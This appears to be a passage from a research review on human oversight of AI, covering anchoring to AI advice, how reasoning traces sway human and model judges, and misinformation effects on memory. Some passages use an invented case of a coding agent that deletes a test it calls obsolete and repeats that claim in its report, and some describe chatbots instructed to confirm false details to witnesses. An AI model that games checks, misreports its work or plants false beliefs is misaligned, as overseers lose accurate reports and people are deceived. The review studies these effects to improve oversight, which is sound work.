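If anchoring comes from stopping too soon, people with more time should move further from a wrong answer. Rastogi and colleagues tested this with 47 online workers who predicted whether students would pass a class. The workers practised on 15 cases and learned that the AI was 85% accurate. They then judged 36 cases while seeing the AI's predictions, and had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each. In eight of these cases, the researchers had reversed a correct prediction. Workers disagreed with these false predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. The trend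 was only just statistically significant.

A second experiment, with 479 workers, was less encouraging. Some worked without AI, while the rest had the AI and different amounts of time, with some groups getting 25 seconds whenever the AI's confidence was low. On low-confidence cases where the AI was wrong, people working alone were right 61.8% of the time, compared with 37.5% for those with the AI and 25 seconds and 36.4% for those with the AI and about 18 seconds. Extra time alone therefore did little. Accuracy reached 43.8% in a group that had the extra time and also saw that the AI's confidence was low. No group saw the AI's confidence without the change in timing, so the experiment can't show whether seeing it would have helped on its own.

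Collins objects to calling any of this anchoring bias, because the workers were reasonably relying on false information about the AI's accuracy. They had been told it was 85% accurate, and their practice cases confirmed this, but it was right on only 58% of the test cases in the first experiment and about 60% in the second. Collins also notes that the conditions that made workers less likely to follow wrong predictions also made them less likely to follow right ones, so overall accuracy barely changed. And we can't tell from agreement with the AI whether someone adjusted from its answer or simply deferred to it.

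### Is moving halfway a bias?

A movement of half the distance is not evidence of bias by itself. Averaging two independent estimates of similar quality usually improves on either, as Bailey and colleagues note, and averaging gives the advice a weight of 0.5. More generally, if neither party errs systematically in one direction, the weight that minimises the expected squared error is

best weight = (s² − rst) / (s² + t² − 2rst)

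Here s and t are the standard deviations of the person's and the model's errors, and r is the correlation between those errors. The best weight on the model's answer is 0.5 if the errors are equally large. If the errors are uncorrelated, the best weight is 0.8 when the model's errors are half as large as the person's and 0.2 when they are twice as large. If the model's errors are twice as large and the correlation is 0.5, the best weight is 0.

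In the pathology experiment, the AI's estimate was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate in 297 cases and further away in 234. The AI was therefore probably about as accurate as the experts or somewhat better, so giving its estimates about half the weight looks reasonable on average. But experts also gave some weight to predictions that made their estimates worse, though it is unclear how many of those they could have recognised.

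To tell bias from sensible averaging, researchers need to know how accurate the person and the model each are and how much their errors overlap, measured on cases where people worked alone. They also need a group that judges twice without advice, to show how far estimates drift. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants who thought an AI was more accurate gave it more weight, and those more confident in their own prior gave it less. This is consistent with sensible averaging, but it produces the wrong weight if those beliefs are wrong.

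For yes-or-no verdicts, researchers can compare how often people override correct and incorrect advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode about 28% of correct advice and 39% of incorrect advice, so they had some ability to tell the two apart. Changing the display affected how often they followed the AI, but not how well they distinguished correct from incorrect advice.

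Acceptance rates can be estimated without asking everyone for an initial verdict. In some of their datasets, Berger and colleagues inferred acceptance by comparing people who saw the advice with a group that did not. If 60% of the unaided group disagreed with the AI on a case and only 30% of the advised group did, an estimated half of those who would otherwise have disagreed accepted the advice. This method suits overseers who see the AI's answer first and so never give an initial verdict.

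The cleanest test of anchoring uses an answer that contains no information. Hütter and Fiedler, in *Advice taking under uncertainty*, presented the same numbers either as advice or as arbitrary anchors. People gave the arbitrary numbers less weight but still moved towards them. *Are quality assessments in science affected by anchoring effects?* reports that researchers' ratings of papers they had cited shifted with citation counts, which may indicate quality, and also with access codes, which are unrelated to it. An oversight experiment could show reviewers a confidence score that they know came from a random number generator. Any movement towards the score would be anchoring, because it contains no information. A real answer could have a stronger effect, because a plausible answer gives people more reason to look for evidence that fits.

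## What displayed reasoning does to verdicts

A model's answer can influence a person's verdict even without any reasoning. To measure what the reasoning adds, experimenters must show some people the answer alone and others the same answer with the reasoning. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 did this or something close to it. They used model-written text, so they provide direct evidence about displayed reasoning, but their participants were online workers and people recruited in university classes, not professional overseers.

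### Judging exam answers with and without a trace

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recruited high-school graduates to judge answers by DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, to problems from a very hard Indian entrance exam for engineering degrees. Participants knew enough mathematics, physics and chemistry to follow the problems, but usually not enough to solve them. Each saw eight problems with the model's answers, four right and four wrong, and said whether each answer was right. They earned 25 cents for each correct verdict.

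There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the problem and the answer. Each of the others also saw one of the following:

- R1's full reasoning trace
- a summary of that trace in under 250 words, written by GPT-4o mini
- a one-sided explanation, in which another model argued that the answer was right
- a two-sided explanation, in which the same model gave reasons why the answer might be right and reasons why it might be wrong

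Palod and colleagues report each group's recall, which is the share of right answers that people accepted, and precision, which is the share of accepted answers that were right. Because half the answers were right, these two figures also give the share of wrong answers that people accepted:

false-acceptance rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

The table shows the results, with the sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c) calculated from them.

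| Shown with the problem | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 61% | 53% | 0.19 | −0.18 |
| Answer and trace | 76% | 55% | 0.57 | −0.42 |
| Answer and summary | 65% | 52% | 0.32 | −0.21 |
| Answer and one-sided explanation | 75% | 58% | 0.46 | −0.44 |
| Answer and two-sided explanation | 68% | 47% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

People who saw the trace accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw the answer alone, but only about 2 points more of the wrong ones. Another table in the paper gives slightly different figures, with both groups accepting 54% of the wrong answers. These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative". Text that only persuaded would have raised both rates by similar amounts, but the trace group had the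 highest sensitivity of the five groups.

Palod and colleagues also state that traces and one-sided explanations "significantly increased false trust" compared with the answer alone. They define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. By that definition, false trust was highest in the answer-alone group, at 47.3%, compared with 41.9% in the trace group and 43.9% in the group with one-sided explanations. In a footnote, they attribute the high answer-alone figure to participants' limited knowledge. That may well be the reason, but it would also mean that the trace made up for some of what participants didn't know.

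The trace group was also more lenient, and leniency is the real problem in these figures. With the answer-alone group's criterion and their own sensitivity, they would have accepted about 68% of right answers and 46% of wrong ones, which is almost exactly what the group with two-sided explanations did. So a two-sided explanation seems to have informed people about as well as a trace did, without making them more willing to accept answers. Half the answers were wrong and the same money was at stake for either mistake, so the best criterion was 0. Every group was too lenient, and the trace group was among the worst. Some leniency was reasonable for participants who expected a model to be right more than half the time.

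### How firm those differences are

Each percentage in the table is based on about 100 judgments from about 25 people. The paper's tests compare the other groups only with the two-sided group, so they omit the comparison that matters most for oversight, between the trace and the answer alone. The trace and two-sided groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy or in how often they accepted right or wrong answers.

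Two differences in verdicts did reach statistical significance. People who saw only the answer were less accurate than those who saw two-sided explanations (p = 0.032), and people who saw one-sided explanations accepted more wrong answers than those who saw two-sided ones (p = 0.017). But both results come from a regression that adjusts for differences between people and problems. When Palod and colleagues compared the raw proportions, the confidence intervals for both differences included zero.

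A rough calculation for the missing comparison, treating every judgment as independent, gives a sensitivity gain of 0.38 with the trace (95% interval about −0.1 to 0.9) and a fall in criterion of 0.24 (about 0 to 0.5). The trace may therefore have mainly informed people, mainly persuaded them, or done some of each, and the data don't show that traces are harmless or that they are useless.

The participants' own ratings give a stronger reason for concern. After each verdict, people who had seen reasoning said whether it had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 56.5% of traces. The published percentages make it possible to work out how often people accepted right and wrong answers in each case:

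| The reader found the trace | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 89% | 84% |
| Not helpful | 53% | 22% |

When people felt that a trace had helped, they accepted nearly every answer and could barely tell right ones from wrong ones, but they did much better when they felt it hadn't helped. The causation may partly run the other way, because people rated the trace after giving their verdict, and someone who has just accepted an answer may be inclined to call the reasoning helpful. Still, an overseer who feels they have followed a trace should not take that feeling as much evidence that the answer is right.

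The trace's effect also seemed to depend on how well people knew the subject. Among people who said they could not solve a problem, accuracy was 46.7% with the answer alone and 58.9% with the trace. Among those who said they knew the answer immediately, it was 80.0% with the answer alone and 63.6% with the trace. A trace may help people who can't solve the problem themselves but distort the judgment of people who can. However, these subgroups are small, participants sorted themselves into them, and the paper doesn't test the difference.

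Participants could also check the reasoning only against the problem and their own knowledge. Palod and colleagues intended this, because people who can verify an answer may ignore the explanation. By contrast, a reviewer with an agent's log can use it to find false statements in the trace.

### Solving problems with the model's help

Overseers may also need to work out an answer for themselves while a model's reasoning is on the screen. Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, studied this with 559 people in the United States, who each answered ten questions modeled on the logical reasoning section of the US law school admission test. Participants had to consult a chatbot at least once per question. Some saw only its answer, some saw the answer with a summary of its reasoning, and some saw a full reasoning trace and could then press a button to reveal the answer.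 The models behind the chatbot got five of the ten questions right, so anyone who always copied it would have scored five.

| | Mean score | Mean estimate of own score | Trust in the AI (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.18 | 7.92 | 3.61 |
| Summary and answer | 6.11 | 8.07 | 3.83 |
| Full trace, then answer | 5.46 | 7.91 | 3.80 |

Summaries raised trust but did not improve scores. This comparison is the cleanest in the experiment, since both groups used GPT-5, and the closest to what most users now see.

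People with the full trace scored 0.72 points lower than people with the answer only, about half a standard deviation. Fernandes and colleagues had preregistered the opposite prediction. But the full-trace group also used a different model. GPT-5 doesn't expose its full reasoning, so the researchers gave this group gpt-oss-20b, a smaller model with downloadable weights. They chose questions on which the two models performed equally well, but the models could still differ in style and in how plausible their mistakes looked. The display order also differed, because full-trace participants read the reasoning before they could see the answer, which should have given them a chance to form their own view. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of a long trace from the effects of the model and the display order.

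All three groups overestimated their scores, by 1.74 questions with the answer only, 1.96 with summaries and 2.44 with full traces. The gap was widest with full traces because that group scored lower than the answer-only group but gave almost identical estimates. Within each group, estimates had almost no relation to actual scores, with correlations between 0.07 and 0.10. Participants were slightly more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, by about 5 to 7 points on a 100-point scale, and neither kind of reasoning reliably changed this difference. If overseers are similar, they can't rely on their own confidence to detect when a trace has misled them.

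Participants' descriptions of what they did suggest that a trace could lower scores by leading people to rely on the model instead of working out their own answers. In the full-trace group, 35% said they mainly took the model's answers, and 31% used the reasoning to guide them through the problem. Only 21% worked out their own answer first and then compared it with the model's. Another 10% found the trace a burden, and one of them asked the chatbot to "dumb it down". Among participants shown summaries, 28% mainly took the model's answers and 29% compared them with their own. The full-trace group's average score was also the closest to 5, the score that copying every answer would have produced.

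These participants were answering questions, not grading the model, so the finding about scores applies to oversight by analogy. The tasks overlap, though, because deciding whether to follow a chatbot requires judging whether it is right.

### Finding the faulty step

In some reviews, the overseer has to check the reasoning itself. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested whether the format of the reasoning affects how well people find errors in it. They used problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in all six of the formats they compared, and planted a single error in some of the written solutions. Fifty people then looked for errors. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct solutions in which people reported an error. The last column shows how often people identified the step with the error when a solution contained one.

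| Format | Preferred overall by | False-alarm rate | Planted errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Subproblems solved in order | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A reusable template applied to the problem | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| The majority result of several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |

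The most popular format, a plan followed by its execution, was among the worst for finding errors. Plain reasoning was best on both measures. Lim and colleagues conclude that people's preferences are a poor guide to what helps them verify. That is partly true, but participants most often named the subproblem format as the one that made errors easy to locate, and they located 90.5% of errors in it. They didn't notice how often it made them see errors that weren't there.

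The false-alarm rates are uncertain because each person judged each format only once in this task. Each format therefore had at most 50 judgments, split between correct and flawed solutions. Rates of 7.7% and 20.8% would correspond to about 2 false alarms in 26 solutions and 5 in 24. The gap between 95.5% and 57.1% of errors located is harder to attribute to chance, but the errors also differed between formats. For factual questions, Lim and colleagues could plant clean errors in only two of the formats, so the subproblem and template formats had a different mix of mistakes from the rest.

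A false alarm is the opposite error from the leniency in the exam experiment. Some readers may become too suspicious when they are shown reasoning and told to look for mistakes. An overseer's task therefore probably affects whether a trace makes them stricter or more lenient, and results from people who judge answers may not apply to people who check each step.

### Fluency and length

One common explanation for why reasoning persuades people is processing fluency, the ease with which someone takes in information. People tend to take this ease as a sign that a statement is true or that they have understood it. A well-organised argument for a wrong answer can be as easy to read as one for a right answer. Palod and colleagues suspect that expert-sounding phrases in their traces had a similar effect, leading readers to assume the answer was sound.

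The fluency explanation is plausible, but Fernandes and colleagues found only weak support for it in their questionnaire data. People who saw either kind of reasoning rated the interaction as more interesting and exciting, and people who gave higher ratings overestimated their scores more. Once the analysis included these ratings, trust had no clear effect of its own. But the rise in ratings from seeing reasoning accounted for only 0.067 standard deviations of overestimation, or about a seventh of a question on the ten-question test. Participants also gave the ratings after the test, so those who thought they had done well may have rated the interaction more highly for that reason. And the ratings measured interest and excitement, which are different from ease of reading.

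Length is another possible explanation, since a long trace can look thorough. In the exam experiment, full traces made people more lenient than summaries did, which fits this idea. But the one-sided explanations, which were also limited to 250 words, made people as lenient as the full traces did. These explanations all argued for the answer, which suggests that advocacy can make people more lenient even when the text is short. Fernandes and colleagues found no difference in trust between full traces and summaries, which also weighs against length as the explanation.

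Length could protect readers in some cases. Fernandes and colleagues cite a theory that explanations that take effort to read should reduce undue reliance on AI, but the full-trace group in their own study did not show this effect. A reader who gives up on a long trace might go back to the evidence or might just accept the answer. None of these experiments varied length alone.

### Statements of certainty

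The effect of a model's stated certainty is easier to isolate, because an experimenter can add or remove a single sentence. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed each of 68 people six answers to factual questions, all with step-by-step reasoning. Half came with correct reasoning and half with reasoning that contained a planted flaw. The reasoning ended with a sentence expressing certainty, a sentence expressing doubt, or neither.

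People accepted 96% of answers after a sentence expressing certainty, 91% with no such sentence and 84% after one expressing doubt. Their confidence in their own decisions fell in the same order, from 5.96 to 5.59 to 5.31 on a seven-point scale. The sentence expressing certainty appeared equally often after correct and flawed reasoning, so within the experiment it did not indicate whether the reasoning was correct, much like the arbitrary numbers in anchoring experiments. But participants had no way of knowing this, and outside the laboratory a doubtful tone may be a good reason for caution.

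The flaws in the reasoning had a somewhat smaller effect. People accepted 94% of answers with correct reasoning and 86% of those with flawed reasoning. The 86% can't be read as an error rate, because an answer can be correct even when the reasoning behind it is flawed. The published example asks whether Miami is on the American West Coast, and the answer is no in both versions. The flawed reasoning puts Miami in California, but it also puts the city on the Atlantic and so reaches the right answer. Someone who noticed the mistake and still accepted the answer would have been correct.

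Several participants said that a mismatch between reasoning and answer made them warier. Sun and colleagues found no significant difference between showing the reasoning at once, after a delay or only on request. But their experiment had no group without reasoning, so it is better evidence of which kinds of reasoning persuade people than of whether showing any is better than showing none.

### Believing that the text shows how the answer arose

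Readers may also give weight to a trace because they take it for a record of how the model got its answer. On that view, an answer reached by steps that look sound should be sound too. The ratings in the exam experiment suggest that people are poor judges of which texts are records. Participants said 83% of the time that one-sided explanations helped them understand how the model had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for traces. But a different model had written those explanations afterwards, using only the problem and the answer.

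*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can tell which parts of a real trace influenced later parts. The researchers took traces for simple arithmetic problems from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B. They deleted one sentence that came before a target sentence and had the model rewrite the target with all randomness switched off. If the new sentence clearly differed in meaning, they counted the deleted sentence as an influence. They then showed participants the target sentence and four earlier ones, exactly one of which was an influence, and asked them to pick it. Participants also saw how the target sentence would have begun without the influencing sentence.

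Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 of these questions. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and the best participant reached 48%. Neither a scientific background nor experience with AI made a difference, and people who took longer over a question did no better. On half of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, but that sentence was correct on only 40% of those.

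One question shows what the deletion test measures and where it falls short. The problem says that James runs three 60-metre sprints, three times a week. Early in the trace, the model restates these facts, then writes that it will break the problem down step by step. A little later, it writes that each sprint is 60 metres. By the deletion test, this last sentence depends on the one about breaking the problem down, because without that one the model began a different sentence, about what it should find first. Most people would probably guess that the sentence about sprint length depends on the restated facts.

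But the number 60 also appears in the problem, so the model could still read it there after the restatement was deleted. A deletion test misses any sentence whose content is available elsewhere, even if the model normally uses that sentence. It also counts any change in what the model writes next, even if the final answer stays the same. A reader could fail this test and still check the arithmetic correctly. Accuracy also depended heavily on which model wrote the text. It was 37.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9% for Qwen3-32B, which is below chance.

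The result therefore matters more for verdicts on why a model did something than for verdicts on whether its answer is right. In the invented coding case, the agent's reasoning called the test obsolete, so a reviewer would naturally conclude that the agent deleted it for that reason. Levy and colleagues give reason to doubt that people can identify such causes by reading the reasoning. The agent might have deleted the test even if it hadn't called it obsolete, and the reviewer could find out only by changing the reasoning text and running the agent again.

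### When the judge is a model

An automated judge can assess the same answers with and without the reasoning and, unlike a person, not remember the first attempt. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had ten models do this. In one test, the small model Qwen3-8B answered 500 factual questions and got 23.2% right. The table shows how a weak judge and three stronger ones responded to Qwen3-8B's reasoning. Each cell gives the value without the reasoning, then with it. The acceptance rates, sensitivity and criterion are calculated from the published error rates.

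| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84% → 96% | 50% → 86% | 1.02 → 0.65 | −0.50 → −1.39 |
| GPT-4o | 89% → 83% | 30% → 29% | 1.73 → 1.51 | −0.35 → −0.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 91% → 75% | 45% → 23% | 1.49 → 1.40 | −0.62 → 0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91% → 56% | 29% → 8% | 1.88 → 1.59 | −0.37 → 0.64 |

The weak judge became far more lenient. Tu and colleagues describe the strong judges as more selective and say that they sometimes use the reasoning effectively as evidence. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught many more wrong answers, but GPT-4o caught hardly any more. Claude also rejected 44% of the right answers, up from 9%. Its agreement with the answer key rose from 75.8% to 84.0% mainly because more than three quarters of the answers were wrong, which favors a strict judge. If half of them had been right, its accuracy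 would have fallen from about 81% to about 74% at the same acceptance rates. None of the four judges had higher sensitivity with the reasoning than without it, and the declines are small enough to be chance. The changes in criterion are large for every judge except GPT-4o, with the weak judge becoming more lenient and the strong ones stricter.

On a set of school mathematics problems, the mix of answers instead made the weak judge look better than it was. Qwen3-8B had solved 94% of these problems correctly. When it judged its own answers with the reasoning in view, its agreement with the answer key rose from 75.2% to 94.6%, but only because it accepted 99% of the answers. The share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 40% to about 87%. Anyone who tests a reasoning display on human judges, using a model that is nearly always right, could likewise conclude that the display improves judgment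 when it only makes people accept more answers.

When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and the reasoning, every judge, including the strong ones, accepted more answers after seeing the reasoning. Tu and colleagues suggest that its better-constructed reasoning misled all of them. That would be worrying for oversight, since the models that most need checking also write the most convincing text.

To see what the judges responded to, Tu and colleagues also inserted four true but irrelevant statements into the reasoning, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, and left the answer unchanged. When the statements came at the start, Qwen3-8B's acceptance rate fell from 91% to 61% and GPT-4o's from 48.6% to 18.4%. When they came at the end, the rates fell only to 86% and 39.2%. Tu and colleagues interpret this as an effect of fluency, but the judges may also have sensibly inferred that a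 model that brings up irrelevant facts has probably made a mistake.

These judges had to give a verdict without reasoning first, and newer models now outperform them all. Among human judges in the exam experiment, those who could not solve a problem judged its answer more accurately with a trace, while those who already knew the answer did worse. These subgroup results are only tentative evidence, but they suggest the opposite of the idea Tu and colleagues started from, that novices are misled by fluent explanations while experts use them as evidence.

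## The misinformation effect: when later statements change memory of the evidence

The experiments on displayed reasoning measured people's immediate verdicts, not what they later remembered. A reviewer who remembers that a test was skipped, when the log recorded that it was deleted, makes a kind of error that psychologists have studied in eyewitnesses. This error is called the misinformation effect, in which misleading information that people encounter after an event makes their memory of it less accurate. Nearly all the evidence comes from people who watched films or slides or read news articles, so it applies to overseers only by analogy.

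### Event, false statement, test

In a typical experiment, people see an event, read or hear something misleading about it, and then take a memory test. A control group does the same, but without the misleading information.

Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer ran an early version of this experiment in 1974 with films of car accidents. Loftus, Sutton and colleagues (2025) recount in *The history of an idea* that viewers estimated higher speeds when asked how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other than when the verb was "hit". A week later, those asked about cars smashing were also more likely to say they had seen broken glass, although the film showed none and the question had not mentioned it. The verb alone apparently led some viewers to remember a detail that fitted it.

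*Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory* (Loftus, Miller and Burns, 1978) tested whether false statements could change people's memory of what they had seen. In the first experiment, 195 students saw 30 slides of a red Datsun driving up to a junction, turning and knocking down a pedestrian. They saw each slide for about three seconds. Half the students saw a stop sign at the junction and half saw a yield sign. They then answered 20 questions, one of which asked whether another car had passed the Datsun while it was stopped at the stop sign or, in another version, the yield sign. For about half the students, this question named the wrong sign. After 20 minutes on an unrelated story, the students saw both versions of the slide and picked the one they remembered. They were right 75% of the time if the question had named the correct sign and 41% if it had named the wrong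 one.

Guessing would have given 50%, so some students must have been choosing the sign mentioned in the question. But the gap of 34 points overstates the harm, because the accurate question may have helped the students who got it. A second experiment included a group whose question mentioned no sign. With 30 students in each group, 70% were right after an accurate question, 63% after a neutral one and 43% after a misleading one. The groups were small, but the results suggest that the false statement lowered accuracy by about 20 points and the true one raised it by about 7.

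Another of the 1978 experiments resembles oversight a little more closely. Eighty students saw slides of a different accident and then read a three-paragraph description, supposedly written by someone who had much more time to look at the slides. Students picked the correct slide 55.3% of the time when the description had got the detail wrong and 70.8% of the time when it hadn't mentioned the detail. An overseer who reads an agent's reasoning is in a similar position, since the agent seems to have looked more closely.

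The effect is well established. *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us*, a meta-analysis of 480 studies with 59,079 participants, found an average loss of accuracy of 0.735 standard deviations. Results vary so much between studies that the paper suggests treating the effect as a family of related phenomena. The average is therefore a poor prediction for reading a model's reasoning, which differs greatly from the settings studied.

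### What happens to the original memory

Loftus had argued before 1978 that the new information alters the stored memory, so the yield sign replaces the stop sign and no reminder will bring the stop sign back. Another possibility is that both memories survive but the newer one blocks access to the older. In that case, a reviewer might still recall the deletion given a good cue, such as the name of the missing file. Loftus and colleagues accepted that their experiments couldn't decide between the two accounts, since a memory that nobody has managed to retrieve might still be retrieved later.

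People might also remember both signs but confuse where each came from, and so place the yield sign in the slides. Or they may never have stored the sign they saw, in which case the question filled a gap in their memory. To check this second possibility, the researchers asked 90 other students to complete a diagram of the accident right after the slides. Overall, 45% put in the correct sign. When the diagram showed a car near the junction, which drew attention to that spot, the figure rose to 60% for the stop sign and 52% for the yield sign. At least half the students had therefore stored the sign.

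But memories of the sign did not last. In a larger experiment with 648 students, as many as 87% were right when tested immediately, but students whose questions had not mentioned a sign did no better than chance within two days. After that, students had hardly any memory of the sign for a false statement to alter or block, so the statement must mostly have filled gaps. Likewise, when a reviewer skimmed a long log a week ago and now reads the agent's account of it, the account probably mostly fills gaps.

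### Memory, or only the answer

In 1985 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza argued that the standard test can't show that misinformation harms memory at all. Suppose people see a thief with a hammer and later read that it was a screwdriver. Let m be the share who still remember the hammer at the test. In the control group everyone else guesses, so

control accuracy = m + (1 − m)/2

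In the misled group, let a be the share of those who have forgotten the hammer who remember reading about a screwdriver and choose it. Let t be the share of those who do remember the hammer but trust the written account more. Then

misled accuracy = m(1 − t) + (1 − m)(1 − a)/2

If m is 40%, the control group scores 70%. With a at 60% and t at zero, the misled group scores 52%, even though as many people remember the hammer as in the control group. If a quarter of the misled people who remember the hammer defer to the written account, the score falls to 42%, about what Loftus and her colleagues found for misled students. A large misinformation effect can therefore appear even if no memory has changed.

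McCloskey and Zaragoza's modified test leaves out the false detail. People choose between the hammer and a new item, such as a wrench. Having read about a screwdriver no longer helps them pick an answer, so those who forgot the hammer have to guess. Both groups should therefore score 70%, unless the misinformation destroyed or blocked the memory of the hammer, in which case the misled group should do worse. They found that the misled group did about as well as the control group. In a later experiment with this kind of test, misled people again matched the controls for accuracy but answered more slowly, whether they were right or wrong. So misinformation does seem to interfere with memory in some way, even when it doesn't reduce accuracy.

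Deference explains part of the effect. Loftus and colleagues tested for it by telling students about the manipulation afterwards and asking which sign they had seen and which one the questionnaire had named. Only 12% of the 17 misled students who had picked the wrong slide now named both signs correctly, but some may not have wanted to contradict the answer they had just given. The psychologist Polczyk also told participants about the manipulation, then asked what the film and the written narrative had each contained. A substantial number remembered the film correctly but had still given the false answer in the memory test.

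Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues (2026), in *The misinformation effect*, repeated the traffic-sign experiment online, with an accident staged in the video game *Grand Theft Auto* and false statements from supposed fellow witnesses. They found the effect again. It shrank but remained when they offered four answers instead of two and had people bet points on their choice, so deference can't fully explain it. In a third experiment, people met the misleading account before the original event, and the effect vanished. The researchers think this fits overwriting or blocking better than the idea that the false detail is merely more active in memory, though they caution that the order alone might explain it.

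A reviewer's false report does the same damage to an inquiry that relies on it whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. A reviewer who remembers the deletion but defers to the agent may mention it if asked what they themselves saw in the log. If the reviewer has lost the memory or never formed one, someone has to check the log again.

### False details from a chatbot

Two experiments have used language models to supply the misinformation. In the first, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery, two and a half minutes long. The participants then fell into four groups of 50:

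- a control group that went on to the memory test without any questioning
- a group that filled in a survey of 25 questions, five of them misleading
- a group that answered the same questions from an "AI police chatbot" with a fixed script
- a group whose chatbot used GPT-4 to comment on each answer

One misleading question asked whether there was a security camera in front of the store where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot. If a participant said yes, the GPT-4 chatbot confirmed the answer and added that the camera had probably recorded the vehicle and perhaps the robbers' faces. The chatbot also challenged participants who doubted a false detail. When one participant wasn't sure that any robber had a tattoo, it replied that this answer did not match its records and that a tattoo would have been easy to miss. The participant later reported having seen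 one.

All groups then answered 25 questions on a seven-point scale from "definitely no" to "definitely yes", and nearly all participants answered them again a week later. Chan and colleagues counted a false memory whenever someone answered above the midpoint on a question about one of the five planted details. The table shows false memories as a share of those five answers.

| | Same day | A week later |
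|---|---|---|
| No questioning | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot with a fixed script | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot with GPT-4 feedback | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The fixed-script chatbot did not differ significantly from the survey in how many false memories it produced, so having a machine ask the questions made little difference. A model that gave feedback, agreeing with a false detail and elaborating on it, produced more false memories than one that only mentioned the detail.

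Chan and colleagues stress that the false memories from the GPT-4 chatbot lasted the week. But false answers in the control group almost doubled during that week, so the gap between the two groups shrank from 25.6 points to 16.4. The first memory test may have caused the rise in the control group, because its questions introduced the false details to people who had not encountered them before.

People who had talked to the GPT-4 chatbot also had higher confidence scores for their false memories. On a scale from 0 to 3, they averaged 1.02, compared with 0.48 in the control group. A week later, the averages were 1.12 and 0.68. Any answer that counted as a false memory scored at least 1, so an average of 0.48 is possible only if people without false memories were counted as zeros. The higher scores may therefore partly reflect how many people had a false memory, as well as how sure they were.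 Confidence in true memories was about the same in all groups. Familiarity with the technology did not clearly protect people. Those who had used chatbots less were more susceptible, but so were those with more experience of AI in general.

In the second experiment in *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) had 180 people read an article about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in the United Kingdom. Hedrih (2026) describes the procedure in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*. After a short distraction, participants read an AI-written summary of the article, discussed the article with a chatbot, or did neither. The summary and the chatbot were each honest for some people and misleading for others, which made five groups of 36. Participants then said whether each of 15 points,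 ten real key points and five false ones, had appeared in the article.

People who had talked to the misleading chatbot accepted more false points and recognised fewer real ones than any other group. They were also less confident about the real points than people in the honest groups. In the robbery experiment, by contrast, people stayed confident in their true memories. The misinformation from the chatbot may have made people doubt their memory of the article in general.

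The misleading-summary condition most resembles what overseers read, because the summary is a model's short account of a text the reader has already seen. Pataranutaporn and colleagues state that the summary increased false memories, while Hedrih reports that the increase was too small to rule out chance. Both statements can be true of the same data. With 36 people in each group, the study would miss an effect half the average size in the misinformation literature about two times in three, so the result is weak evidence that summaries are safe.

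In both experiments, the researchers planted the falsehoods on purpose. Chan and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to confirm the false details, and the MIT Media Lab, where the work was done, describes the second experiment as exploring "deliberate exploitation of this vulnerability". The experiments show that text from a model can distort memory when someone designs it to. A reasoning trace that gets a detail wrong by accident and wasn't written to persuade a witness may have a weaker effect.

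### Claims that a trace repeats

The same claim may appear many times in a trace. The coding agent could call the test obsolete while planning the fix, just before the deletion, and while checking the results, then repeat the claim in the summary and the final report.

O'Donnell, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental and meta-analytic evidence that source variability of misinformation does not increase...*, separated the effect of repeating a false claim from the effect of hearing it from several people. In their first experiment, 267 students watched 20 minutes of a television drama about a bank robbery and then read three interviews with supposed witnesses. The false details appeared once or three times, and the interviews came from one witness or from three. Students who had read a false detail once chose the right answer 56% of the time, compared with 46% for those who had read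 it three times. On details that the interviews did not falsify, the figures were 70% and 68%. The number of witnesses made no significant difference: students were right 49% of the time after one witness and 52% after three.

A second experiment replaced the transcripts with videos of three women who looked and sounded different. The number of witnesses still had no effect. Repetition lowered accuracy from 61% to 54% in one comparison, but a drop from 57% to 54% in another could have been chance. O'Donnell and colleagues pooled 19 results on repetition from 12 studies and found an average effect of 0.38 standard deviations (95% interval 0.18 to 0.59). The pooled effect of the number of sources was −0.01.

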